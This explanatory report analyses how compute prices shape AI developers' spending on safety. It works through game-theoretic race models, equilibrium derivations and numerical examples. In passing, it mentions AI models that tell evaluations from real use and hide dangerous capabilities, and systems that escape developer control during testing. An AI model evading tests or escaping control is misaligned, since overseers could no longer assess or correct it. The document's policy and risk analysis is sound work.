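# The safety tax: how compute pricing affects spending on AI safety

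## What a safety tax is, and why the price of compute matters to it

Companies that develop advanced AI systems do most of their work on specialised chips in data centres. Together, the chips, the data centres and the electricity they use are usually called compute. Developers measure it in computing time, such as chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A developer can use compute to make a system more capable, for example by training a larger model for longer, or to make it safer, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by searching for the ways it fails. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of $100 million and a chip-hour costs $2 (both figures are invented). It can buy 50 million chip-hours. If it uses 45 million for capability, it has 5 million left for safety, and every extra hour of safety work leaves one hour less for capability.

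The safety tax is the extra cost of building or running a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. An AI developer can often choose to pay only part of it, or none. The $10 million that this developer spends on safety compute may therefore well be less than the full tax.

Safety and capability work both use compute, so a change in its price affects both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers to work out whether a price change leads them to cut back on safety or on capability.

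### Where the phrase comes from

"Safety tax" is a variant of "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between having a system that robustly tries to do what he wants and having a competent one. The tax was the gap between the two, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

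LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two ways he saw of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it so that accepting it takes less will. According to the same page, a developer who faces no tax has no reason to release an unaligned system, while under a maximal tax, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

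Christiano used the term fairly narrowly. A reader commenting on his post on the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, points out that his chart applies the tax only to alignment, not to making systems competent or coping with their effects on society. Jensen and colleagues adopt his definition but apply it to anything that lowers the chance of a disaster, and this broader sense is the useful one for questions about prices.

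### What the tax consists of

Part of the safety tax is extra training and testing before release. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called these costs "development taxes" and included researchers' time, compute and payments to human raters. He roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they came to 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the underlying model. InstructGPT belongs to a much earlier generation of systems, and testing has become harder since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

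Delay is another part of the safety tax. Leike's team needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product. The process later took about three months because the team could reuse data and code. During each month of delay, a company loses revenue if customers are waiting and falls behind if it is racing competitors.

Monitoring a system in use also costs money every time the system runs. A developer might, for example, have a second model check each request and each answer. The post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* argues that developers could keep costs down by reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If one task in a hundred cost ten times as much as each of the others, the total bill would rise by only 9 percent. This approach depends on knowing in advance which tasks are dangerous.

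The last part is lost capability, and many technical papers mean only this by "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the term as the general performance a model loses when developers train it further on safety data. Leike proposed measuring this loss by how much more compute a safer model needs, each time it is used, to match its earlier performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, but counting only the extra attempts, as he does in the first case, gives 30 percent.

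Much of the safety tax consists of compute, but not all of it. Cheaper chips do little to help a company that is short of safety researchers. Jensen and colleagues leave staff out of their model partly because, when prices change, a developer can adjust how many machines it has more easily than how many skilled people it employs.

The tax can also be zero or negative. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which hardly anyone would buy unless they were safe. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no alignment training. In this case, the aligned model was the better product. We can't assume that protection against rare catastrophes will also attract customers, because they have no way of noticing it.

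The size of the tax strongly affects whether developers accept it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example: the world could avoid catastrophe from AI by building only systems as weak as those of 2010, but this proposal is hopeless because developers would have to give up nearly everything that makes the technology valuable. At the low end, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) recommends its own method, adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data, partly because it needs no new algorithms and reduces general capability only slightly.

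### A safety tax is not a compute levy

In politics, "AI tax" generally means a tax that raises money for the government. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, list proposals to tax computing power, the energy it uses, or the windfall profits of AI companies. To avoid confusion, this report calls a government charge on chips or computing time a "compute levy". The economist Brian Albrecht opposes the idea in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He borrows a distinction from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood between charging for the stock of chips and data centres a company holds and charging for the flow of computing it does with them.

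Most such proposals have little to do with catastrophic risk. In *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff propose taxing the gross receipts of US data centres to help communities and workers, and they expect data-centre construction to continue. Others are meant to reduce computing. For example, the Cato Institute (2026), which is critical of new taxes, quotes the economist Simon Johnson in favour of a compute tax to slow automation.

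A levy on all compute raises the safety tax along with the cost of capability, because safety work runs on the same chips as everything else.

### What a compute price is, and who can move it

The simplest compute price is the rental rate, which is what a cloud company charges for an hour on one chip. For a developer that buys its chips, the comparable figure is the purchase price divided by the hours the chips will run. A $30,000 chip that runs 80 percent of the time for three years costs about $1.43 an hour, before electricity, buildings and staff (the figures are again invented). For many purposes, the cost per unit of useful work is a better measure. If a new chip rents for twice as much as the old one but does three times as much work in an hour, the same training run costs a third less.

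Some of the largest developers have no visible price for compute because they run their own data centres, which makes a levy harder to design. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff propose estimating receipts from a company's costs, which include rent, wages, electricity and a portion of the value of the buildings and equipment, plus a profit margin. The company still bears an opportunity cost, since it could have rented the computing time to somebody else.

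In their model, Jensen and colleagues measure the price of compute relative to the value of winning the race. The developer's choice depends on this relative price, which halves if the rent on a chip stays at $2 while the expected prize doubles.

Chip makers, cloud companies and governments can all affect the price of compute. A chip maker with few competitors can charge more, or charge some buyers more than others. Cloud companies already favour particular developers, and Jensen and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. Governments subsidise compute as well as tax it. US law lets companies write off the full cost of some equipment at once, which makes data centres cheaper to build, and the Senate staff's white paper proposes ending that for new data centres. Export rules affect the price by restricting supply. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise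 US tech companies* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, as part of an effort to limit China's ability to train its best models on them. A developer restricted by such a rule has to find a more expensive source or use worse chips, so its cost per unit of work rises even without a tax.

The size of these effects depends on elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows a one percent change in another. If the price of petrol rises 10 percent and drivers buy 3 percent less of it, the elasticity of demand is −0.3. Elasticity also applies to production. If 1 percent more compute makes a model 0.5 percent better on some scale, the elasticity is 0.5. If that elasticity stays constant, doubling the compute makes the model about 41 percent better.

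### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

An externality is a harm that someone causes to others without paying for it. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't pay for the fish that the village downstream can no longer catch, so it pollutes more than it would if it owned the fishery. Similarly, an AI disaster could harm vast numbers of people who have no stake in the company responsible, and a developer that considers only its own losses will ignore most of that harm.

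Because of competition, this problem can persist even when a disaster would be bad enough to hurt the developer too. For example, two shops on a street might both stay open until nine, although both owners would rather close at six, because an owner who closed early alone would lose the evening's customers to the other. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour, even if the result is good for no one.

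Two AI developers now take the place of the shops. The winner of their race gets a prize worth 100, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 20. Each can be careful or hasty. If they behave alike, each wins half the time; if only one is hasty, the hasty one wins 70 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is 10 percent when both are careful, 20 percent when one is hasty and 30 percent when both are hasty. These made-up numbers give the following average results for one developer.

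| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 43 | 20 |
| Developer is hasty | 52 | 29 |

Each developer does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose haste and end up with 29 each, when by both taking care they could have had 43 each and a third of the danger. A developer that takes care reduces its own chance of winning, while its rival shares the benefit of the lower risk. Raising each developer's own loss from a disaster weakens the temptation to be hasty, but with these figures the loss must exceed 110, more than the prize, before care becomes the better choice. The table also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a disaster did 1,000 of harm to the rest of the world, the move from two careful developers to two hasty ones would add an expected harm of 200 that neither developer has any reason to consider.

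Real companies may discount the danger further. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that many AI start-ups see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than a rare and uncertain liability. It also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is consistent with underspending, but the survey measured opinions, not budgets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that developers in the United States and China are already minimising the tax, and points to laboratories that closed their safety teams. That evidence is thin, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

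Competition does not always have this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same conflict between individual and collective interest, and notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. In the table, the outcome would change if rushing won the race less often.

Suppose the price of compute doubles, so the developer with $100 million can buy 25 million chip-hours instead of 50 million. It could keep all 5 million hours of safety work and cut capability from 45 million hours to 20 million, which would double its safety spending to $20 million for the same amount of work. It could halve both. Or, to stay competitive, it could keep 24 million hours for capability and leave 1 million for safety. The danger also depends on how capable the system is, since a weaker system may need less work to make it safe. *Compute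 pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the model, says that developers' reactions depend critically on how quickly safety becomes more costly as systems improve. The question for the models is whether a developer cuts safety or capability more when compute becomes more expensive.

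## A model of developers who buy compute and race

Jensen and colleagues needed a model in which developers pay for both safety and capability. Earlier models of AI races mostly treated a developer's capability as given, so they had no place for a price.

### The earlier race, in which capability is given

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the race on which much of the later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Its safety level is the probability that its system works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 causes a disaster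 60 percent of the time.

A team's caution depends partly on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and explains that at an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The second team can win only by setting its safety at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team's expected payoff from undercutting it is about 0.2. Its expected payoff from losing is the same, because the leader has a 40 percent chance of success and the second team values that success half as much as its own. It therefore has no reason to undercut. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its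 safety and overtake. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make this race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to two thirds when every team's capability is public.

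Teams in this race spend no money. Taking care only slows a team down, so a government or a chip maker has no price to change.

### Buying capability and safety

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys as much compute as it likes at a price r per unit. It uses Xp units for capability and Xs units for safety. The developers choose at the same time, and each knows the others' circumstances. Two equations turn compute into results (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

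p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is capability and s is safety. B and A are their respective productivity factors, so a developer with twice the B gets twice the capability from the same compute. Beta (β) is the elasticity of capability, the percentage by which capability rises when capability compute rises by 1 percent. Alpha (α) is the same measure for safety.

Theta (θ), which links the two equations, is the percentage by which safety falls when capability rises 1 percent and safety compute stays the same. If theta is 2, a developer that doubles its capability without adding safety compute keeps a quarter of its safety. If theta is 0, capability doesn't affect safety, and if it is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe. When theta is high, the safety tax grows quickly as systems improve.

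Jensen and colleagues chose this form, a power law, because experiments had found that neural networks tend to improve with compute in this way. They had much less evidence for the safety equation.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ). More capability compute makes a developer more likely to win and, when θ is positive, more dangerous.

The safety measure s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster. If s = 9, the odds are 9 to 1, so the probability of no disaster is s/(1+s) = 9/10. Doubling s to 18 reduces the chance of disaster from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

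Each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total capability. With capabilities of 3 and 2, the stronger developer wins 60 percent of the time. The weaker one can still win, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it always lost once all developers had set their safety levels.

The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. The losers receive nothing. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and every developer loses an amount d. If sigma (σ) is the probability that no developer causes a disaster, one developer's expected payoff is

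u = σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xs + Xp).

The first term is the prize times the chance of getting it, the second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is the compute bill. All three are expressed as fractions of the prize. None of them includes the harm to the rest of the world, which is an externality.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no separate disaster cost, but its enmity parameter plays much the same role. Rescaling one model's payoffs to match the other's shows that enmity equals 1/(1+d), where d is the disaster cost. A disaster cost of zero corresponds to an enmity of 1, at which a developer considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, and a disaster cost of 0.5 to an enmity of two thirds.

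These developers have no fixed budget, unlike the one with $100 million in the earlier example. They buy compute as long as another unit is worth its price, so they can add safety work without taking machines away from capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) Which assumption fits better depends on whether a developer can get more chips by paying more. A company that has spent all the money it can raise, or that faces a chip shortage, is closer to having a fixed budget.

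### Who can cause the disaster

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their base case, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and the risks are independent, so sigma is the product of the developers' probabilities of not causing a disaster. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and sigma is the average of those probabilities, weighted by each developer's chance of winning.

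Suppose a careful developer has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, a careless one has a 60 percent chance, and the careful one wins 70 percent of the time. If both can cause a disaster, sigma is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. If only the winner can, sigma is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81 percent.

The number of competitors matters too. With five developers who are each 90 percent safe, sigma is 59 percent in the base case and 90 percent in the alternative.

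The winner-only version suits a danger that arises when somebody deploys the decisive system, while the base case suits dangers that any advanced project creates, such as a system escaping its developer's control during testing. A company doesn't have to be in the lead for that to happen, so the base case seems the better starting point for frontier AI. However, a developer far behind the leaders probably adds less risk than the multiplication implies.

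In the base case, safety is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits equally from it no matter who paid. A developer's gain in capability, by contrast, reduces its rivals' chances of winning the prize. Jensen makes both points in a tutorial on the model, *Safety and performance with competing managers*.

### What each developer spends

At a Nash equilibrium between two identical developers, each wins half the time, so q is 1/2, and calculus gives fairly simple conditions for what they spend. Jensen and colleagues solve the model numerically and do not state these conditions. The derivation below starts from their base-case equations, but neither it nor the worked numbers that follow come from their paper.

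Consider first a developer that buys 1 percent more safety compute. Its safety odds s rise by alpha percent. A 1 percent rise in s raises the probability s/(1+s) by 1/(1+s) percent, which is a small effect if the developer is already safe. Altogether, then, sigma rises by α/(1+s) percent. A higher sigma is worth 1/2 + d to the developer, because it has a half chance at the prize and avoids the disaster cost. The extra compute costs 1 percent of the safety bill. At the best choice, the gain equals the cost, so

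r·Xs = (1/2 + d)·α·σ/(1+s).

The left side is safety spending, the quantity of safety compute times its price. On the right, 1/2 + d is what the developer loses if a disaster happens, and alpha is how well safety work responds to compute. The factor 1/(1+s) is the chance that the developer causes a disaster, so a developer with little danger left to remove spends less. Sigma appears because a developer gains less from being careful if its rival is likely to cause a disaster anyway. Together the two developers lose 1 + 2d in a disaster, so each takes into account half of their joint loss and none of the loss to anyone else.

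One percent more capability compute raises capability by beta percent. In an even race between two, each 1 percent of extra capability adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of winning. It also lowers s by theta percent, which costs the developer part of what it has at stake. Setting the net gain equal to the extra cost gives

r·Xp = β·σ·[1/4 − (1/2 + d)·θ/(1+s)].

The 1/4 represents the incentive to race, and the term after the minus sign represents the incentive to hold back, because a more capable system is more dangerous to its own developer. This term grows with theta and with the developer's stake, and shrinks as the developer becomes safer. Sigma multiplies the whole bracket because a prize isn't worth much effort if a disaster would probably destroy it.

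These conditions explain some of the plots in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. When theta is zero, Jensen finds that a higher B raises capability and leaves safety unchanged. This is because B then appears in neither condition. Both developers become more capable for the same money, but neither improves its chance of winning or has any savings to put into safety. A higher A raises both capability and safety. If safety research becomes more productive, sigma rises, the prize becomes more secure, and both developers spend more trying to win it.

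### One equilibrium in numbers

Suppose alpha, beta and the disaster cost d are all 0.5, theta is 2, and A is set so that each developer ends up with s = 9. (If r and B are both 1, A is about 0.91.) Each developer then has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, so sigma is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Safety spending is (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.81/10, or 0.0405. Capability spending is 0.5 × 0.81 × [0.25 − 0.20], or 0.02025. Each developer therefore uses two thirds of its compute for safety. If the prize were worth $100 billion, each would spend about $4 billion on safety and $2 billion on capability. Capability spending is so low because the extra danger (the 0.20 in the bracket) cancels four fifths of the reason to race (the 0.25).

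The following table shows why neither developer moves. In every row, safety compute stays at its equilibrium level.

| Change in capability compute | Chance of no disaster | Payoff to a developer that makes the change | Payoff to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| One developer doubles it | 74% | 0.219 | 0.112 |
| One developer halves it | 85% | 0.229 | 0.365 |
| Both developers halve it | 90% | 0.347 | 0.347 |

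A developer that doubles or halves its capability compute alone ends up worse off. If both developers halved it, each would still win half the time, the chance of disaster would fall from 19 to 10 percent, and both would be better off, as with the careful and hasty developers earlier.

In this model, the safety share of compute can fall as developers become safer. Suppose safety research becomes productive enough to give each developer s = 19, with alpha, beta, theta and d as before. Sigma rises to 0.90, while the safety share falls from two thirds to a quarter. Developers spend proportionally less on safety because they have less danger left to remove and a stronger reason to race. An outsider therefore can't tell from a low share alone whether safety is neglected or easy, and a share as high as two thirds isn't evidence of a careful industry.

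The result also depends on who can cause the disaster. In the winner-only version, a developer's own safety matters only in the half of cases it wins, so its stake falls from 1/2 + d to (1 + d)/2, here from 1 to 0.75. If A and everything else stay the same, each developer becomes slightly more careless, and its chance of causing no disaster falls from 90 to about 87 percent. The world is still safer, with sigma rising from 81 to about 87 percent, because it faces the risk from one developer instead of two.

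### How the authors solve the model

The two conditions don't give the equilibrium directly, because s and sigma on the right side depend on the compute on the left. The algebra is harder still when developers pay different prices or differ in productivity. Jensen and colleagues therefore compute the equilibrium by repeated best responses. Their program starts with a guess at what every developer buys. It then calculates each developer's best purchase, assuming the others stick to their previous choices, and repeats this with the new figures until they stop changing.

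In the example above, with r = 1, suppose the program's initial guess is that each developer buys 0.05 units for safety and 0.05 for capability. The best response to those purchases is about 0.033 for safety and 0.019 for capability. The best response to these new amounts is about 0.040 and 0.020, already close to the equilibrium of 0.0405 and 0.02025.

When the figures stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, apart from a small numerical error. The process isn't certain to settle, though Jensen and colleagues report that it works quite well in practice. A race could also have more than one equilibrium, and the program might find only one. They say this rarely happens, except where payoffs jump suddenly, as they may when extreme values make a developer prefer to produce nothing.

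Their general claims rest on many such solutions. They begin with a hypothesis, for example that raising the price always improves safety when theta is above some level. They then solve the model at a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they consider likely, and accept the hypothesis if it holds every time. They describe the results as robust observations about how the model behaves, not mathematical proofs. An exception could lie between the points they tested or in a region they thought unlikely. The conditions above provide an independent check for identical developers, but most of the claims about unequal developers have no such support. Even a full proof would not show that the equations describe real developers.

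### What the model leaves out

Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race. In reality, an increase in the price of compute might drive out a small company, and a fall might attract new ones. In the base case, the number of developers directly affects the risk, so entry and exit could matter as much as what the existing developers do. Jensen and colleagues say their version is likely to represent situations with entry and exit poorly.

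Firms in Dziuda's model may keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports her explanation that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model have the same incentive, since one that gave up would still lose d if its rival caused a disaster.

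The model also leaves out time. Developers choose once, one of them wins, and a disaster either happens or doesn't. They can't fall behind and catch up, learn from an accident, or use this year's safety research on next year's system. Jensen and colleagues leave a version with several periods to future work, and some researchers have since built such models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every date while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The firms risk disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of that knowledge. However, they pay no direct cost for development, so the model has no compute price.

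*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models a race month by month. Safety knowledge builds up and protects every later system, so delay has a benefit that Jensen and colleagues' model can't represent. A higher compute price might improve safety by giving researchers more months to work, even if developers never changed how they divide their compute. But slower progress also means more months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's model, a slower race is safer only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

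Jensen and colleagues' model leaves out data as well as staff, and its only use of compute is research. When compute becomes more expensive, a real laboratory might hire more people to make better use of the machines it has. That could reduce the effect of the price on safety, capability or both, and the model doesn't show which. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. He also includes a third use of compute, serving customers, which takes 45 percent of it when his laboratories develop at full speed. A developer like that could respond to a higher price by serving fewer customers, without cutting its research.

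Finally, capability in Jensen and colleagues' model is useful only for winning, and the prize is the same however capable the winner's system is. They acknowledge in a footnote that their claim about very large subsidies would no longer strictly hold if developers valued advanced AI for its own sake. The assumption also affects the example above. If A is divided by ten, so that the same compute and capability give a tenth of the safety odds, sigma falls only from 81 to 77 percent, because both developers cut their capability compute by about 87 percent and still compete for the full prize. With theta at 2 and d at 0.5, developers spend on capability only if s is above 7, so two identical competing developers can never end up with a sigma below about 77 percent, however difficult safety becomes. Real developers earn money from more capable systems even when they aren't ahead, so they would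 have a reason not to cut capability compute this deeply, and a steep safety tax could be considerably more dangerous than it is in the model.

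## When dearer compute makes AI safer, and when it does not

When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and capability. Cutting safety work makes their systems more dangerous, but cutting capability work makes them safer, provided that stronger systems are harder to make safe. To determine which effect is larger, Jensen and colleagues propose (Claim 1) that among identical developers, a higher compute price raises aggregate safety (σ, the probability that no developer causes a disaster) if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

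Alpha measures how strongly safety responds to compute, beta measures how strongly capability responds to it, and theta measures how much extra capability reduces safety. In the paper's main illustration, alpha and beta are both 0.5, so alpha/beta is 1. Aggregate safety then rises with the price of compute when theta is above 1 and falls when theta is below 1.

A developer that doubles its capability compute has to multiply its safety compute by 2^(θβ/α) to stay as safe as it was. If alpha and beta are equal and theta is 2, it needs four times as much safety compute, so safety takes up a growing share of the total. If theta is 0.5, it needs only 1.41 times as much, and the share shrinks. Claim 1 can therefore be restated as the claim that dearer compute helps when staying safe requires a growing share of compute. Jensen puts it much the same way in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*,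 and describes the result as a reframing of the idea that slowing AI development may improve safety.

Two of the plotted examples accompanying this work fit the rule. *Safety and performance with competing managers* uses a simpler model in which capability doesn't affect safety, so theta is effectively zero. In that model, both safety and capability fall as the price rises. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* plots a case with a theta of 1.5 and alpha and beta of 0.5, in which the chance of a safe outcome rises when either developer's price rises.

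### An error in the paper's introduction

The introduction to the paper by Jensen and colleagues mistakenly reverses the condition in Claim 1 when it summarizes the first result. It says that safety rises with the price of compute if and only if safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to capability spending, or α > θβ, which is equivalent to θ < α/β.

The abstract correctly states that raising the price of compute promotes safety when capability scales faster than safety. The introduction later says that cheaper compute reduces safety if stronger systems need enough extra effort to make them safe, which also agrees with Claim 1. The conflicting sentence in the introduction therefore looks like a slip, but anyone who reads only the introduction would recommend a higher price in exactly the cases where the model predicts harm.

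### The scaling argument and its gap

Jensen and colleagues explain Claim 1 by supposing that a developer multiplies both its safety compute and its capability compute by the same factor c. This multiplies its safety odds s by c^(α−θβ). If θβ is greater than α, the odds fall as c rises, so a developer that cuts both kinds of compute in the same proportion becomes safer.

If two developers each have safety odds s of 9 to 1, sigma is 0.81. With alpha and beta at 0.5 and theta at 2, halving all their compute raises s to 12.7 and sigma to 0.86. If theta is 0.5 instead, the same cut lowers s to 7.6 and sigma to 0.78.

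This would settle the question if a higher price made developers cut both kinds of compute in the same proportion. Something similar happens in a simpler contest where rivals buy only one thing. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves a contest in which each player's chance of winning is its share of all the bids. The paper's formula implies that two identical players each spend a quarter of the prize, whatever a unit of bidding costs. If the unit cost doubles, each player bids half as many units.

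AI developers spend on both safety and capability, and the balance between them can change. When a rise in the price of compute makes a developer safer, the developer tends to spend less on safety and hold back less on capability. Both reactions lower its safety again. The scaling argument leaves out these reactions, and without a further step we can't rule out that they reverse the result.

### Completing the argument

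The missing step follows from the two equilibrium conditions for each developer's spending. The derivation below and all the worked numbers in the rest of this section start from the equations of Jensen and colleagues but do not come from their paper.

Let Ms be the money a developer spends on safety compute and Mp the money it spends on capability compute. Let k stand for 1/2 + d, a developer's stake in avoiding a disaster. In these terms, the conditions already derived for two identical developers are

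Ms = k·α·σ/(1+s)

Mp = β·σ·[1/4 − k·θ/(1+s)]

with σ = s²/(1+s)². The price r appears in neither of them, so a price change affects spending only by changing s. The amount of compute is spending divided by price. Putting this into the equation for safety gives

s = (A/B^θ)·r^(θβ−α)·Ms^α·Mp^(−θβ).

The power of r is the scaling argument again: if spending stayed the same, a 1 percent higher price would change s by θβ − α percent. But Ms and Mp change as well. When s rises by 1 percent, they change by the following percentages:

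es = (2 − s)/(1 + s) for safety spending

ep = 2/(1 + s) + 4kθs/[(1 + s)(1 + s − 4kθ)] for capability spending

Taking these reactions into account, a 1 percent higher price changes s by (θβ − α)/D percent, where

D = 1 − α·es + θβ·ep.

If D is positive, the sign of the effect depends only on whether θβ exceeds α (Claim 1). If D is also above 1, developers' reactions make the effect smaller than the scaling argument implies.

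The requirement that D be positive is a stability condition. If s rose slightly by accident, developers would adjust their spending, which would change s again. The equilibrium is stable in the sense needed here if this second change adds less to s than the accident did. Otherwise s would keep rising, and developers would move away from the equilibrium.

The condition holds in most cases of interest. When theta is zero or positive and developers buy some capability compute, ep is positive. Since es is always below 2, D must be positive if alpha is at most 0.5 or s is at least 2. The condition can fail only when safety work is highly productive and developers are very unsafe. For example, with an alpha of 1 and a theta of zero, D is negative at any equilibrium where s is below 0.5, meaning that each developer has less than a one in three chance of avoiding a disaster. At such an equilibrium,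 a higher price would accompany higher safety, even though theta is below alpha/beta. The program that Jensen and colleagues use would tend to move away from such an equilibrium, which may be why they don't mention the exception.

The same steps give the threshold α/β for any number of identical developers, and also when only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues report that their numerical tests supported Claim 1 under both assumptions about who causes the disaster.

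### Two examples in which the price doubles

In both examples below, alpha, beta and the disaster cost d are 0.5, each developer starts with s = 9 (so sigma is 0.81), and the price r then rises from 1 to 2. Theta is 2 in one example and 0.5 in the other. The safety productivity A also differs, so that both examples have the same starting point. Amounts are per developer, and spending is given as a fraction of the prize.

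| | Theta = 2, before | Theta = 2, after | Theta = 0.5, before | Theta = 0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate safety (σ) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Safety odds (s) | 9.0 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Safety compute | 0.0405 | 0.0192 | 0.0405 | 0.0220 |
| Capability compute | 0.0203 | 0.0129 | 0.0810 | 0.0384 |
| Safety spending | 0.0405 | 0.0384 | 0.0405 | 0.0439 |
| Capability spending | 0.0203 | 0.0259 | 0.0810 | 0.0768 |
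| Safety share of all compute bought | 67% | 60% | 33% | 36% |

With a theta of 2, more expensive compute slightly lowers the chance of disaster, from 19 to about 18 percent. Under the scaling argument alone, it would have fallen to 14 percent, but the developers undo most of that improvement. As they become safer, they raise their capability spending by 28 percent and cut their safety spending by 5 percent. D is 5.15 at the starting point, so only about a fifth of the direct effect remains for small price changes.

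With a theta of 0.5, doubling the price of compute raises the chance of disaster from 19 to 21 percent. The developers respond by spending 8 percent more on safety, but that isn't enough to offset the higher price. D is only about 1.5 here, because capability matters less to safety and the developers weren't already holding back much.

### Safety compute, safety spending, safety share and aggregate safety

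Making companies spend more on safety is not the same as increasing safety. People discussing a policy's effect on safety could reasonably have in mind any of four quantities in the examples: safety compute, safety spending (safety compute times its price), the safety share (here the fraction of a developer's purchased compute that goes to safety) and aggregate safety.

When theta is 2, safety compute falls by 53 percent, safety spending by 5 percent and the safety share by 7 percentage points, yet disaster becomes less likely. An auditor who saw only the developers' accounts would conclude that the developers had become careless. When theta is 0.5, safety spending and the safety share both rise, which would reassure the auditor, but disaster becomes more likely.

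A price rise can make AI safer even when developers cut safety compute more than capability compute. With a theta of 2, they cut safety compute by 53 percent and capability compute by 36 percent, yet the safety odds rise by 8 percent and capability falls by 20 percent. Jensen and colleagues explain that a price rise can help because developers "reduce performance more than safety", which is true only of results, not of compute. With a theta of 0.5, developers cut capability compute more than safety compute, and safety still falls.

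The formula for es is positive when s is below 2 and negative when s is above 2, so safety spending becomes a misleading guide once each developer has better than a two in three chance of causing no disaster. Above that point, any price change that makes the developers safer also makes them spend less on safety, and the reverse. Below it, spending and safety rise together. A developer there gains little from its own caution because its rival will probably cause a disaster anyway, so an improvement in safety gives both developers more to protect. At s = 2 with two developers, sigma is only 0.44. If the model is right, anyone who thinks the present race is less dangerous than that should expect spending and safety to move in opposite directions when the price changes.

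The turning point rises with the number of developers. For n identical developers it is s = n, so five developers would each need better than 5 to 1 odds. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the turning point for two developers falls to s = 1.

If alpha, beta, theta and the disaster cost stay the same, the ratio of safety to capability spending always falls as s rises, as dividing the two spending conditions shows. Any price change that makes identical developers safer therefore lowers their safety share.

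A developer that bought more safety compute would still make its systems safer if nothing else changed. The misleading pattern arises because the price of compute affects several things at once, including how much danger safety spending has to address.

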